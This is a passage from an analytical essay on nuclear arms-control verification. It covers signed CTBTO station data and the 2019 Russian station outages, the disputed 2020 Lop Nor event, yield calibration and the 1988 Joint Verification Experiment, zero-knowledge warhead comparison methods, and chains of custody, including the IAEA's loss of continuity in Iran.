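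Some sensors lie deep underground or beneath the sea, where putting a signing device next to the instrument was impractical. An intruder who reached the cable between them could alter a reading before the device signed it. Crawford and Chadwick argue that the number of stations limits the damage. A host that falsified one seismometer would also have to worry about stations in neighbouring countries and instruments of other kinds. They conclude that signatures helped because this spread of stations and people already existed, and would not have created trust without it. Users who didn't understand the system tended to find it more trouble than it was worth.

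### The stations that went silent in 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear agency. Radiation levels rose in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. American experts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days after the explosion, the two closest radionuclide stations stopped sending data, according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). A simulation posted by Lassina Zerbo, the head of the CTBTO, suggested that particles from the blast had been about to reach them.

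Five of the seven such stations in Russia eventually stopped sending data. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) lists them as Dubna, Kirov, Zalesovo, Peleduy and Bilibino. The CTBTO paid for the stations, and Russia's Defence Ministry ran them.

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations were having "communication and network issues". On 20 August, Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were operating again and sending the missing data, and he praised the Russian operators for their cooperation. The same day, the Russian news agency Interfax quoted deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying that Russia supplied radionuclide data voluntarily and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business. By 23 August, the CTBTO had reported the return of only those two stations.

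Ryabkov had some grounds for this position, since the treaty had not entered into force and an engine accident is not a nuclear test. But the case shows that even under a binding treaty, a signature would let the recipient detect an altered reading without forcing the host to send its readings.

Signatures make late data more useful. Anne Pellegrino, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, told Bushuev and Lasica that the stations had probably kept recording while the data stayed in Russia. If they had also kept signing, the CTBTO could check the delayed data as reliably as any other. But if someone had switched off the air samplers, there would have been no data from them to send later.

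Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the same centre, calculated the odds of such failures happening by coincidence. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports his conclusion that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of one another, and even less likely to do so just after a nearby radiological accident. For example, if each of seven stations had a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of failing in a given week, the chance that five or more would fail independently in the same week would be about 6 in a million.

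This is a strong argument against five separate breakdowns. But Russia blamed a network problem, and one fault in a shared network could silence several stations at once. The calculation doesn't distinguish such a fault from an order to stop transmitting. The timing and Ryabkov's remarks are better evidence of an order. The two nearest stations stopped just when their data would have become interesting, and Ryabkov pointed out that transmission is voluntary, which a government with a broken network has little need to do. Other stations that used the same links could have provided a further test, since a real network fault should have affected them too.

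Despite the silence, Pollack notes, Russia's own weather service reported four isotopes in Severodvinsk that confirmed nuclear fission, though they revealed little else about the engine. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at the Middlebury Institute, thought the silence was itself informative. "Making guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification," he wrote.

A treaty could go further and treat missing data as a violation. The specification for the plant that may process 1,000 units a month could require thirty signed readings, so that the host couldn't produce a valid certificate if one were missing. But the treaty would have to allow for equipment failures. If it let each station be offline for 5 per cent of the year, a host could use all 18 days at once, whenever it chose. Peleduy and Bilibino were back within 12 days of the explosion, so their outage could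 have fit within that allowance. The treaty would have to make the allowance shorter or let the monitor visit when a station stopped sending data.

### How long a signature stays trustworthy

The network depends on nobody being able to forge a signature without the secret key. That assumption is part of the trusted base, and it weakens with age. The CTBTO adopted the US signature standard, which included DSA, in 1999. Two decades later, Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, reported that the standard's hash function had known weaknesses and that the network's 1,024-bit keys no longer gave an adequate safety margin. The CTBTO planned a gradual move to ECDSA, a version of DSA based on elliptic curves, and in 2018 it tested the new signatures at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. It also added support for another signing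 device after the maker of the stations' preferred one announced in 2017 that it would stop production.

ECDSA also requires the signer and everyone who checks the signature to use the same curve. If one of two rival states supplied the curve, the other would have to trust that choice, since a state that knew of a weakness affecting a few curves could try candidates until it found a weak one. The two states could avoid this by generating a curve from random numbers they both contributed, provided that each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

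A fairly chosen curve won't help if someone discovers a weakness in elliptic-curve signatures generally, and signature schemes can fail suddenly. In his 1985 paper, Simmons treated a scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir as the most practical place to hide messages. J. M. Pollard broke that scheme in the week after Simmons presented the paper. ECDSA has survived far more scrutiny, but a powerful enough quantum computer would break it.

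If someone breaks the stations' signature scheme, the danger is forgery rather than eavesdropping, because the test-ban network's readings are already open to all its member states. A host that could forge its station's signature could replace a damaging reading before it left the country. Even without forging anything, a host confronted with a genuine record of a test could reply that the signature was no longer proof. A state that discovered the weakness first could keep it secret while its rival kept relying on the signatures.

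Stations that run for decades will have to change signature algorithms several times, each time before anyone can forge signatures under the old one. In the procedure that Crawford and Chadwick describe, a station signs its new key with its old key. Once the old signatures can be forged, this no longer shows that the new key is genuine, and a team has to visit the station with the host's permission. Message formats also need room for longer signatures, which are harder to accommodate on a seabed detector than on an office computer. The organisation in Crawford and Chadwick's study set aside 40 bytes per frame for a signature, but the smallest signature under ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, takes up 2,420 bytes.

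Old records need protection as well. If several states already hold copies of a reading, a forger who breaks the signature scheme years later can't replace it without being noticed. The CTBTO could also re-sign its archive under a new standard before the old one fails.

Going back to shared keys would avoid the problem of quantum computers, since Mukhortova and Afonin note that shared-key codes, unlike ordinary signatures, resist quantum attack. But the network could then no longer prove to third parties who had produced a reading. Each state in a chained design could instead use its own algorithm, so that neither has to trust the other's mathematics. That would bring back the host's original fear, because the monitor could easily hide messages in an algorithm the host doesn't know. It would be safer for a new treaty to have every reading signed under two unrelated public standards and to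 let the host contribute to the random numbers, as Desmedt proposed. A forger would then have to break both standards before the states replaced either one.

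## What is left to dispute when the sensor data are genuine?

A valid signature on a reading doesn't settle what the reading means. In August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign pictures using C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a picture came from. The service was aimed mainly at media organisations. A propagandist could pay actors to stage a riot, photograph them with such a camera and publish the signed picture with a caption that says the riot was real. The signature would be valid because nobody tampered with the camera or the picture, which accurately shows the staged scene. Only the caption would be false.

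The Z6III also had a more basic fault. Its multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one, would accept an image file from another camera and sign the result. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that Adam Horshack, a photography forum user, found the fault in early September 2025. He first used it to sign a second camera's photo of a screenshot, then wrote a program that converts any digital image into Nikon's file format. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the camera then signed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

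In a notice to customers, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), Nikon confirmed "an issue" and said it had suspended the service while it worked on a solution. The suspension stopped new users from obtaining digital certificates for their cameras, but PetaPixel notes that existing users could keep signing. Nikon then revoked every digital certificate it had issued, including those of honest photographers. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* adds that the company told customers they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance.

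Better software can stop a camera from signing the pug image, but it can't do anything about the staged riot, because the data are accurate. Governments have similarly accepted the same recordings of nuclear tests while disagreeing about what had caused them or how large the explosion was.

### An accusation about 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the Comprehensive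 Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it.

The same day, Robert Floyd replied that the test-ban organisation's network had detected no event on the date in question "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026).

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nor, China's main nuclear test site. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Later that day, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart.

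Floyd first reported no sign of an explosion and then, eleven days later, reported two events. Both statements can be true, although Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the reason for the change unclear. The second statement described what the instruments had recorded, while the first was an interpretation of the data, in which nothing looked distinctly like a nuclear test. Floyd explained that the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

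China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

The Chinese replies that Liang quotes reject the accusation, but neither they nor the experts in Liang's account suggest that anyone forged or altered the recordings. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear explosions, did its own analysis and also found a small signal at 9:18. The station is outside China, and the network's stations sign their data, so neither accuser nor accused could easily have changed the record.

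### What one station could show

An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, which usually produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR found that the compressional waves from the 2020 event were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But an earthquake sends out stronger compressional waves in some directions than in others, and a single station may lie in one of those directions. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

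A larger event is easier to classify. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, studied a magnitude 4.8 event close to the same test site. Recordings of it from around central Asia looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of China's past nuclear tests.

The number of events is also a problem for the American account. On 23 February, Yeaw described "a probable explosion", more cautious wording than he had used six days earlier. Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he also said the signals indicated a single explosion and were not typical of mining, where crews usually fire many charges in quick succession. In a post quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, the seismologist Steven Gibbons then pointed out another signal in the recording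 Yeaw had presented, from a similar direction and about 10 seconds before the one labelled as the explosion.

A pair of tremors can come from an underground explosion and the later collapse of its cavity, or from two earthquakes, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). If the earlier signal that Gibbons noticed was the first of the test-ban organisation's two events, then the United States labelled the second event the explosion. In that case, the first could not have been the collapse of the explosion's cavity, because it came before the explosion. Gibbons drew no conclusion about the cause in his post.

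The reported locations are also only weak evidence against the accusation. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. If these coordinates were exact, they would rule out an explosion and a collapse in the same cavity, and would place both events outside the site. But at a station 720 kilometres away, a five-degree error in a wave's direction misplaces its source by 63 kilometres, and NORSAR warned that nobody could tightly constrain the location.

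Even a confirmed explosion might not be nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that a few tonnes of chemical explosive could have produced the shaking. Radioactive particles from the site would be far stronger evidence of a nuclear test, but when Osugi wrote, nobody had announced finding any. The United States may have other intelligence, which the Hoover Institution suggests could explain why Yeaw was so confident about an event whose cause Floyd said the data could not establish. The accusation may therefore be correct, but other countries can't check evidence that the United States hasn't released.

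### From 3 tonnes to 1,400

Experts also disagree about how large the explosion would have been. Yeaw estimated 10 tonnes of TNT if the bomb went off in direct contact with the rock. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes. According to the Hoover Institution, a 2012 report by the US National Academies implies about 20 tonnes for the same magnitude.

Decoupling would raise these figures, because a muffled explosion has to be larger to cause the same shaking. Liang cites the National Academies' estimate that a cavity in hard rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, was a factor of 70. Multiplying each estimate by these factors gives the following yields, in tonnes of TNT.

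| Estimate | No decoupling | Cavity in hard rock | Cavity in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORSAR | 3–15 | 60–600 | 210–1,050 |
| Yeaw | 10 | 200–400 | 700 |
| National Academies' 2012 report | 20 | 400–800 | 1,400 |

All of these figures come from one undisputed magnitude. Choosing between them requires knowing what the ground is like, and the experts disagree about that too. Liang notes that China conducted its past tests at Lop Nor in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez say in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the area's salt lake makes it geologically suitable for decoupling. The highest figures in the table assume that China had a suitable salt deposit and that its cavity worked as well as the best one on record.

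### Looking for more evidence

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that China could have used another part of the site, or that a test in the tunnels might have left no visible trace.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reanalyses the test-ban network's recordings from 21 to 23 June. Kitov used waveform cross-correlation, which searches the data for signals with the same shape as a template, the recording of a known event. It can reveal much weaker events than the network's standard method, which mainly looks for sudden increases in signal strength. With 76 templates, Kitov found 30 small events across a region several hundred kilometres wide, including 12 on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day,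 which suggests that most came from mining and other industry.

Kitov gives no verdict on the alleged test, but his results show that small events are common in the region. A faint tremor on the day in question is therefore not suspicious by itself, and the American case has to rest on the shape of the signal. Kitov's method is also limited here because none of its templates is a recording of a known Chinese nuclear explosion. They came from a catalogue that starts in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test.

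China could probably help resolve the question. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have more detailed recordings from their large national network. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its site in Nevada. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the State Department had already objected in 2020 to China blocking the test-ban organisation's access to its sensors. These complaints are that the available data are incomplete, because they leave out the stations best placed to record the event.

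If China released its national recordings now, the United States would have reason to question their authenticity, because nobody outside China would have held a copy and the Chinese authorities would have had more than five years to alter them. The recordings would give better coverage of the event, but they would also raise a dispute over authenticity that did not arise with the Kazakh station's data.

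An inspection could provide other evidence, since sensors that measure gravity and electrical resistance at the surface can reveal underground cavities. But the test-ban treaty allows such inspections only once it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. Even then, its member states would make the final judgement about an event, and they would also have to decide what counts as a nuclear explosion.

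Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment*, reports that on 30 September the US government set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. Scientists had done similar experiments in Nevada. Analysts will have to allow for differences in the rock to apply such results to Lop Nor. The United States and the Soviet Union long disputed a similar adjustment during the Cold War.

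### How large were the Soviet tests?

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The US Senate had still not approved it when Ronald Reagan was president in the 1980s. Michael Krepon, in an article listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, recalls that the treaty was "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating". In 1984, Reagan's administration reported a "likely violation" of the limit. The United States had recorded the Soviet tests on instruments outside the Soviet Union, some of them its own, so it had little reason to doubt the data were authentic.

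Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude with the formula

m = a + b log₁₀(Y),

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The constant *b* is the amount that a tenfold increase in yield adds to the magnitude. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and it depends on the local geology. Under Nevada, hot rock in the upper mantle absorbs much of the energy of passing seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies above older and colder rock that lets more of the energy through. An explosion there therefore looks larger to a distant station than an equal explosion in Nevada.

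Suppose that a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.0 and that two analysts agree that *b* is 0.75. One takes *a* to be 4.45, a value that suits Semipalatinsk. The other uses 4.05, which is closer to the value for Nevada. Rearranging the formula gives

Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

The first analyst calculates 10^(1.55/0.75), or about 117 kilotons, which is legal. The second calculates 10^(1.95/0.75), or about 398 kilotons, which is more than twice the limit. The difference of 0.4 in *a* multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4.

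Adding more stations won't resolve this disagreement. Averaging many readings reduces random error, but if *a* is too low by 0.4, the average will still be wrong by 0.4.

Even the magnitude involves some judgement. On 22 June 2020, the test-ban organisation catalogued a separate event more than an hour after the alleged test, well to the north-west of Lop Nor. According to Kitov, the organisation gave this event a magnitude of 3.87 and a depth of zero. The US Geological Survey appears to have listed it at magnitude 4.1 and a depth of 10 kilometres. Nobody claims that it was a nuclear test, but if it had been, the 0.23 difference in magnitude would have doubled the estimated yield.

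The negotiators of the 1974 treaty had foreseen the calibration problem. They agreed that each country would disclose the geology of its test areas and the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, so that the other could work out *a*. But the countries were to exchange this information only when they exchanged ratifications. The Senate held back partly because of doubts about Soviet yields, but it had to approve the treaty before the United States could receive the data that could have reduced those doubts.

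### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988, the two governments got around this problem by letting each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at close range. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The governments had agreed that each would have a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. Teams from both countries measured both explosions.

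The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable that ran down a hole close to the bomb. A recorder at the surface sent pulses down the cable and timed their echoes from its lower end. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed more and more of the cable, so the echoes came back sooner. Scientists could use these times to work out how fast the shock wave was spreading through the rock. A larger explosion drives the shock wave faster, so they could calculate the yield without knowing how seismic waves travel through the Earth's mantle.

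The method relied on a model too, because the speed of the shock wave also depends on the rock around the hole. The United States considered CORRTEX accurate to within about 30 per cent for large tests if the scientists knew the rock's properties, which was far better than an uncertainty of a factor of 3.4. The visiting team could examine samples of the rock.

Distant stations measured the Semipalatinsk explosion at a magnitude of about 6.0. For a yield of 100 to 150 kilotons, the formula predicts a magnitude of 5.95 to 6.08 if *a* is 4.45, but only 5.55 to 5.68 if *a* is 4.05. The experiment therefore supported the seismologists who had argued that the United States was overestimating Soviet yields, and it meant that a magnitude of about 6.0 at that site was not evidence of cheating.

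One explosion could not clear every earlier Soviet test of suspicion. A suspicious American could also object that the Soviet Union had chosen the site and might have picked one where explosions produced unusually strong waves. Comparing the explosion's signals with those of earlier tests nearby could have revealed a very unusual site, but perhaps not a slightly unusual one.

The experiment showed that close measurement was practical, and in 1990 the two countries agreed on a new protocol that allowed it for any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Senate then approved the treaty, which entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the United States never measured a Soviet explosion under the new protocol.

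### A seventh premise

Under a hypothetical new treaty with the same 150-kiloton limit, the host submits signed seismic readings and a certificate that the yield was legal. The checker can easily confirm the arithmetic, but it needs values for *a* and *b*, which aren't in the readings. If the specification sets *a* at 4.45, an accepted certificate for a magnitude 6.0 test proves only that the formula gives 117 kilotons with that value. The calibration model is therefore a premise beyond the six in the invented plant treaty, and it can be false even if the signatures are valid and every seismometer is accurate.

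A certificate can still help by showing how much depends on the model. The specification could require the lowest value of *a* at which the test would be legal, instead of fixing *a*. For a magnitude of 6.0, with *b* at 0.75, this value is about 4.37. The analysts who prefer 4.45 and 4.05 would then know they only need to find out whether *a* is above or below 4.37, and one well-measured explosion might be enough to settle that.

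The 2020 event at Lop Nor would be harder to treat this way. A certificate could prove that the ratio of compressional to shear waves in the signed data exceeded some agreed value. But the states would first have to agree that earthquakes in the area never produce such a ratio at the Kazakh station, and NORSAR's caution suggests that the evidence doesn't support that claim. They would also need a separate way to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one.

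Calibration also has to be updated when the host changes where it tests. If a host moved its tests to ground where *a* was lower by 0.4, it could explode a bomb 3.4 times as large without raising the magnitude, and its certificate would still pass if it used the old value of *a*. The 1974 treaty offered some protection against this by confining tests to declared areas and requiring calibration data for each geologically distinct area.

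## How does anyone know that the object measured is the object declared?

The provenance of the measured object is especially hard to establish under a warhead treaty. Suppose a host promises to dismantle 100 warheads and brings 100 closed containers to a workshop. The monitor wants to confirm that each container holds a real warhead and not an imitation, but the host won't let anyone look inside because the design is secret.

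Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided this problem by counting missiles and bombers. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

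Engineers at first planned to measure properties that they thought defined a warhead, such as its mass of plutonium. The raw data would be secret, so they would go into an information barrier, a device that displays only "pass" or "fail". The host has to be sure that the device doesn't leak the data, and the monitor has to be sure that it doesn't display "pass" regardless of what it measures. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, doubt that anyone will ever prove both satisfactorily for electronics and software. They add that a fake could have every measured property. Researchers have therefore turned to comparison. The monitor accepts one object as genuine, and every other object has to match this reference, also known as a template or "golden copy".

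### How to compare two warheads without seeing either

When neutrons pass through an object, the dense parts block more of them, so detectors behind the object record its shadow. The shadow of a warhead would reveal its design. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed that the host preload the detectors with the complement of the shadow, so that the two add up to a blank image. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

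Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would count 1,200 neutrons. If the reference warhead lets 500 through at one spot and 900 at another, the host preloads the detectors at those spots with counts of 700 and 300. With a matching warhead in the beam, both detectors finish at 1,200.

The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays there until someone puts the gel under pressure. The tubes contain no electronics for either side to tamper with.

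1. The host makes a batch of detectors and measures how sensitive they are. The inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the rest home to test.
2. The host, working alone, preloads one set of detectors for each object, including the reference.
3. The inspector names an angle and a neutron energy from an agreed list, and the host brings out the sets for that combination. The inspector then decides at random which set goes behind which object.
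4. They expose the objects to the beam. Each side measures the beam with its own counter, so neither has to rely on the other's.
5. They count the bubbles and apply a statistical test that they agreed on beforehand. If every detector is close to 1,200, the objects pass.
6. The inspector picks some detectors, which the two sides reset and expose again. This would catch a host that had supplied dead detectors already loaded with 1,200 bubbles.

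The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. A count that averages 1,200 typically varies by about 35, the square root of 1,200. The host preloads with neutrons, so the preload varies too, and its variation combines with that of the neutrons that pass through the warhead to give what a plain count of 1,200 would show. An inspector could have produced the same numbers with a random number generator, so they contain no information about the design. If the host could instead preload exactly 700 bubbles every time, all the variation would come from the 500 neutrons that passed through the warhead. It would be only about 22, and an inspector who saw enough inspections could work back to the 500.

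The secrecy lasts only while the host is honest. If an object doesn't match its preload, the difference shows up in the bubbles, and the inspector learns something about the object or about the warhead it was imitating. Philippe and colleagues see this as a deterrent to cheating, but an honest host who mixes up its preloads could also give away part of a real design.

The inspector's random choice in the third step guards against a simpler fraud. A host with a fake could preload a set of detectors with the complement of the fake's shadow, which would make the fake look perfect, but the host doesn't know which set will go behind which object. Suppose it presents a genuine reference and nine identical fakes, with nine sets made for the fakes and one for the reference. The sets all end up in the right places only one time in ten. If the test misses 10 per cent of mismatches, the host's chance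 of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. Three independent rounds would reduce this to less than 1 per cent.

Philippe and colleagues hid two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood to stand in for a warhead. They placed seven detectors in a row behind the cubes, tested one angle and one neutron energy, and added up ten exposures for each object to reach about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The matching object gave a flat result, with deviations that chance alone would equal or exceed about 47 per cent of the time. They then tried four fakes, including one with the pattern reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one missing a steel cube. For each of these three, the probability of a matching object giving such a result was below one in a quadrillion.

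In the fourth fake, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and the corresponding figure was 1.3 per cent. An inspector using a 1 per cent threshold for raising the alarm would have accepted the fake. A 5 per cent threshold would have caught it, but would also reject one genuine object in 20. More exposures would better separate fakes from genuine objects.

### Telling isotopes apart

Aluminium and steel are easier to distinguish than two isotopes of the same metal. Vavrek and colleagues point out that the neutron method, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed it in 2014, can't tell weapons-grade plutonium from reactor-grade plutonium of the same shape, even though the host values reactor-grade plutonium less. Their own method uses photons, which the nuclei of each isotope absorb at particular energies before emitting photons in turn. A beam passes through the warhead, which removes some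 of the photons at those energies, and then strikes a foil that contains the same isotopes. The more uranium the warhead contains, the fewer photons the uranium in the foil emits. Only the host knows how thick the foil is, so the inspector can't work out the amount of uranium from the foil's emissions. But two identical warheads should make the same foil emit the same number of photons.

Researchers tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. For the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of nearly the same mass per unit area. They measured each mismatch in standard deviations (σ). Chance alone would produce a mismatch above 3σ about once in 370 comparisons. One all-lead fake, measured twice, differed from its reference by 7.9σ and then 9.8σ. Another, with twice as much lead, differed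 from a thicker reference by 10.7σ, and a fake with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6σ. A genuine object remeasured the next day differed by 1.7σ, mainly because the beam had changed. An alarm set at 3σ would have been right in all five comparisons, while one set at 5σ would have missed the half-lead fake.

These plates were much thinner than a warhead. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could test a realistic uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per angle, and the hardest plutonium design in about five hours. The method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the disguised measurements and might be able to combine several to work out part of the design. The host can guard against this by adding plates of unknown thickness to the warhead.

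A study by Kowitt and colleagues, published in May 2026, limits what the inspector sees even further. A generator fires pulses of neutrons, and slower neutrons take longer to reach a detector two metres away. Uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in weapons, strongly absorbs neutrons that would arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. A circuit counts the neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds, and those that arrive in a later window, when neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 absorbs strongly. The inspector sees only the two totals, in binary, on a row of lights.

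The first count was 0.372 times the second for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 times the second for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of 6σ. This result comes only from the two days when the neutron generator ran steadily, because at other times count rates varied by more than 15 per cent in a single day. The group had no plutonium to test and did not try fakes with the right isotopes in the wrong shape.

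The circuit has no software or programmable parts, only about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. The secret signal reaches only 15 of them. This makes the device much easier to trust than a chip with millions of transistors, but someone still has to establish where the components came from. Kowitt and colleagues describe an earlier proposal in which the monitor supplies several copies of the device and the host takes all but two of them apart. With ten copies, they put the chance of an undetected substitution at about 2 per cent, which is the chance that two particular copies are the ones left intact. If the monitor had tampered with only one copy, that copy would be left intact 20 per cent of the time, so the safeguard also relies on using the last two interchangeably and noticing when they disagree.

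### Where the reference comes from

A cheating host with nine fakes and a genuine reference has a 19 per cent chance of escaping detection in a single round. If the reference is also a fake, identical to the other nine, the host can preload ten sets of detectors to match, and every possible assignment gives a flat result. The host then passes as often as an honest one would, however many rounds the inspector demands. All three methods test whether an object matches the reference, and ten identical fakes meet that specification.

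Vavrek and colleagues write in a footnote that the usefulness of every measurement "hinges on the authenticity of the template". They leave open how to establish that authenticity, because a full answer would require classified knowledge of how a state handles its stockpile.

They do suggest one approach, which Philippe and Kowitt's groups also mention in some form. The inspector arrives without warning at a randomly chosen launch site and takes a warhead at random from a missile on active duty. The inspector's confidence that the warhead is genuine comes from these circumstances rather than from an instrument, since a state that relies on its missiles to deter an attack has a strong reason to arm them with real warheads.

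For example, a host with 400 deployed warheads of one design would have to replace 200 of them with fakes, giving up half of that force, to have an even chance that the inspector picked a fake as the reference. The inspector can make cheating harder by picking three references and comparing them with one another. With 200 fakes, all three would be fake only about one time in eight, and a mixture of real and fake warheads would show up as a mismatch.

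This argument works well for warheads that the host depends on. It is weaker for a design that the host is about to retire, because a missile due for scrapping can carry a fake for its last few months with little harm to the host's security. It also doesn't work for warheads in storage, which nobody expects to use at short notice. New START neither limited nor counted stored, retired or short-range weapons. A treaty that did would need references for designs that may not be on any missile. Random selection also fails if the host learns of the choice early enough to change what is on the missile, or can switch the warhead after the inspector has chosen it.

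### Seals, tags and cameras

To prevent a switch, the inspector has to track the reference from the missile to the measuring room, and then for as long as the treaty uses it. Inspectors call this a chain of custody. The usual tools are tags, surveillance and the seals that nuclear inspectors already rely on. A tag identifies a particular container, like a serial number that is hard to copy, and cameras cover the storage room between visits. All of these need protection from the host, who controls the building. But the host will also want to take the cameras and seals apart to make sure that they don't record anything secret.

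Philippe and colleagues assume that the two sides have agreed on a chain of custody, but their protocol makes it slightly easier to keep. The host needs many images of a warhead to prepare the preloads. Taking the reference warhead away to make them would give the host an easy chance to tamper with it, so the protocol lets the host use its other warheads, which it claims are identical. In the photon method, the foil also needs custody, because a host that changed it between two measurements could fake a match. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that the two sides guard it jointly.

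The methods differ in how well an inspector could recover from a broken seal. The photon method gives the inspector a disguised measurement of the reference. If the foil has stayed under joint guard, the inspector can measure the reference again and check whether the result is the same. A flat image from the bubble detectors can't identify the reference, because every matching pair produces the same image. The inspector would have to compare the doubtful reference with another that had stayed under seal, or return to the launch sites and pick a new one. A method that protects the design better gives the inspector less information for recognising the reference, so it relies more on the seals.

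Custody also has to continue after the test. If a warhead passes the test on Monday but the host can exchange it for a fake before the dismantling on Tuesday, the monitor can't be sure that the real warhead was dismantled.

### What a break in custody has cost in Iran

Inspectors from the IAEA weigh and analyse nuclear material, then rely on seals, cameras and regular visits to treat those measurements as still valid. The agency calls what this custody preserves "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors have lost this continuity twice in Iran.

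The first break came in June 2022, when Iran removed the cameras and other devices that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), some of their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it could not restore this knowledge. New cameras could show what a workshop makes from now on, but not how many centrifuges left it while it was unmonitored.

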